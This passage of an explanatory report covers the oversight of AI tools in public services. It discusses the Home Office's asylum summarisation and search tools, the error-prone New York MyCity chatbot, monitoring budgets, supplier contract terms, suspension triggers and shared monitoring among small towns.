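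Specialists checked every summary in the pilot, but most summaries now reach caseworkers without that check. Illingworth notes that the summarisation tool's feedback inbox received seven reports in four months. If the sample's 22% failure rate applied to tens of thousands of summaries, caseworkers would have received thousands that specialists would fail at a first review. Some caseworkers may have noticed faults and worked from the transcript without reporting them, but seven reports can't show how often that happened.

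In reply to the criticism, the Home Office says trained caseworkers make the decisions and the tools only help them navigate interview records and policy information. It also says it regularly monitors the tools' performance and has committed to publishing updated evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026). Ministers add that caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding.

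That requirement is an important safeguard if caseworkers follow it. But the 23 minutes were saved by reviewing transcripts faster, so Illingworth argues that the saving exists only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. Some of the saving may instead come from caseworkers using the summary to find their way around a transcript they have already read, since users in the pilot described it as a refresher. The Home Office could settle the question by measuring how much of each transcript caseworkers open and how long they spend on it.

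### Poor decisions with or without AI

The tools' effect is difficult to measure because many asylum decisions were poor before either tool was in full use. In *An inspection of asylum casework*, Tuckett (2026), the independent inspector of the Home Office's border and immigration work, reports the share of decisions that the department's quality system rated satisfactory.

| Period | Satisfactory decisions |
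|---|---|
| April 2023 to March 2024 | 45% |
| April 2024 to March 2025 | 51% |
| November 2024 to October 2025 | 54% |

The target was 75%. The search tool reached all offices during the last period, but the improvement began earlier, so the improvement is not evidence that the tool helped. The summarisation tool was not yet in general use, so it could not have caused the poor results.

In a separate check, 37 of 47 decisions to grant asylum lacked sufficient evidence. Inspectors attributed the low quality partly to pressure to work quickly, hurried recruitment and short training. In the 13 months to May 2025, 882 decision-makers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. An inexperienced caseworker is probably less able to notice what a summary or search result has left out.

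The quality figures are uncertain. For the year to October 2025, the Home Office calculated 62% and inspectors calculated 54%, and nobody could reconcile the two. The AI pilots had used the same quality system to compare decisions made with and without the tools.

Tuckett found that the search tool's "effectiveness and reliability were varied". Inspectors' July 2025 survey of decision-makers adds little about its accuracy, because the question on accuracy covered all AI tools together. The survey did show that 38 of 252 respondents had used tools other than the two official ones, which monitoring the official tools would not reveal. Inspectors also found that Copilot and ChatGPT had been used inappropriately in decision letters and interviews, and managers said they had dealt with this.

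The same difficulty affects the Open Rights Group's figures on speed. According to EIN, the group calculated that monthly decisions had fallen by about 42% since April 2026, compared with the same period a year earlier, and that the average time from interview to decision had risen by 29%. Staffing, priorities or the mix of cases could have caused both changes. A fairer test would alternate weeks with and without a tool, as the Colorado trial did.

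### A chatbot that New York City kept online

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. In March 2024, reporters at The Markup, an American news organisation that investigates technology, asked it questions and published the answers. The chatbot wrongly told them that an employer could take a share of workers' tips and that landlords did not have to accept tenants with housing vouchers.

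The city left the chatbot online. Mayor Eric Adams defended it as a pilot that the city would improve, and officials strengthened the warning that its answers might be inaccurate and were not legal advice. In January 2026, The Markup reported that his successor, Zohran Mamdani, planned to shut it down, calling it "functionally unusable" and citing its cost.

The reporters' questions could not establish an error rate, but they covered tips and housing vouchers, which are ordinary subjects for employers and landlords, so a test set or a regular sample of live answers could have found the errors before journalists did. A warning leaves the wrong answer in place. The city could instead have stopped the chatbot from answering questions on the affected topics and linked to the official rules until it passed a new test.

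### Staff, money and the contract

Each assistant needs a named owner who can order tests, spend money and switch it off, with a deputy for absences. The owner needs a lawyer to follow changes in the law and correct the reference answers, and a technician to maintain the document collection, draw samples and compare versions. One person may fill two of these roles in a small office, but the supplier's account manager should not fill any of them.

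For an assistant that answers 500 questions a day, the expert work might look like this:

| Task | Times a year | Hours each time | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mark 150 live answers at 15 minutes each | 12 | 37.5 | 450 |
| Have a second expert mark 30 of them | 12 | 7.5 | 90 |
| Mark 300 test answers at 10 minutes each after a model change | 4 | 50 | 200 |
| Update sources and reference answers after a legal change | 12 | 8 | 96 |
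| Plant errors and measure the reviewers | 2 | 75 | 150 |

The total is 986 hours, or about 60% of a full-time post. At the $80 an hour assumed earlier, that is about $79,000 a year, excluding the technician's pay and the licence. An office should replace these assumed times with its own and fund the work from its permanent budget, because project funds often end at launch.

The contract determines how much of this the office can do. It should provide:

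- at least 30 days' notice before the supplier changes the model, its instructions or the search method, with an exception for urgent security repairs;
- access to the new version for testing, and the right to keep the old one until the new one passes;
- the right to test the assistant at any time and share the results with other public bodies;
- prompt notice of serious errors that the supplier learns about, including errors reported by other customers;
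- the power to switch off one topic or the whole assistant at once, without a penalty.

Thirty days' notice leaves time to mark the test answers, fix problems and test again. But many suppliers rent their model from a larger company and cannot promise more notice than they get. The office should ask who supplies the model and when that company will withdraw the current version. If the supplier can't keep the old version available, the contract should let the office suspend the service without paying for it.

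Public bodies don't always examine suppliers closely before buying. A legal commentary on Mondaq describes a chatbot for carers that central government and many British local authorities appeared to be using. The chatbot asked for sick relatives' names and medical conditions, while the company's privacy notice contained many legal errors and disclaimed responsibility for the advice. The commentary doesn't name the company, so readers can't verify the account. An office can still easily read a supplier's privacy notice and disclaimers before signing a contract.

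### Reporting incidents and suspending the assistant

An incident report should link to the saved record of the answer and state how the error was found, who else received a similar answer, any harm it caused, and how it was corrected. Staff should also report harmful errors that a reviewer caught, because another reviewer might miss the next one. The owner sends serious reports to the supplier and to any regulator the law specifies.

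The office should fix the conditions for suspending the assistant before launch, as it does the pass mark for the test. These conditions are a proposal:

| Event | Response |
|---|---|
| A wrong answer could cost someone a benefit, a home or an appeal | Close that topic the same day and look for others affected |
| At least 13 of 150 sampled answers are faulty | Draw a second sample within a week, and suspend the assistant if it confirms the rise |
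| The supplier changes the model without notice | Show only links to official sources until the test set passes |
| The law changes before staff have updated the sources | Close the topic |
| Reviewers' catch rate falls below the agreed minimum | Require a second reviewer for serious decisions, or suspend use for them |
| Nobody has marked a sample for two months | Suspend the assistant until monitoring resumes |

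The last condition addresses the problem with the Home Office's search tool, which stayed in use after testing stopped. Publishing the limits would also help outsiders. If the Home Office had published a maximum failure rate before launch, people could now tell whether 22% exceeds it.

Suspending the assistant is realistic only if staff can work without it. In a department where people typically leave after 11 months, most officers may soon have never searched the guidance themselves. An office should occasionally practise working without the assistant for a day. Only the owner should restart it, and only after it has passed the relevant tests.

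### Sharing the work between small municipalities

A town with 20 questions a day would need almost as much monitoring as an office with 500, because the sample size depends mainly on the size of the rise it wants to detect. The same programme would cost the town about $16 per answer, compared with 63 cents for the office. Few small towns could pay that, or recruit both a specialist lawyer and a technician.

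Ten towns could share the cost through a municipal association, a county or a national agency. A shared team would maintain test questions on national law, test new versions, mark the samples and negotiate one contract. A group of towns also has more influence over a supplier than one town. If one town finds a serious error, the team can warn the other nine the same day.

However, a shared sample can hide a failure in one town. Suppose ten towns each contribute 15 answers to a monthly sample of 150. If one town's error rate rises from 5% to 30% because its parking rules have changed, and the others stay at 5%, the overall rate rises only to 7.5%. The markers would find about 11 faulty answers on average, which is below the alarm level of 12 or 13.

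Each town should keep its own short test, perhaps 20 questions on local taxes, permits and parking, and run it whenever a local rule or the model changes. It also has to keep its own official who can switch off the assistant, because the town remains responsible for its decisions. The shared team should be able to recommend suspension to every member and publish which towns kept using the assistant against its advice.

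No published trial appears to compare shared and separate monitoring. Towns could start by sharing a test set on one subject that national law governs almost entirely. They could then record how much time it saves and which local errors it misses before they share anything else.
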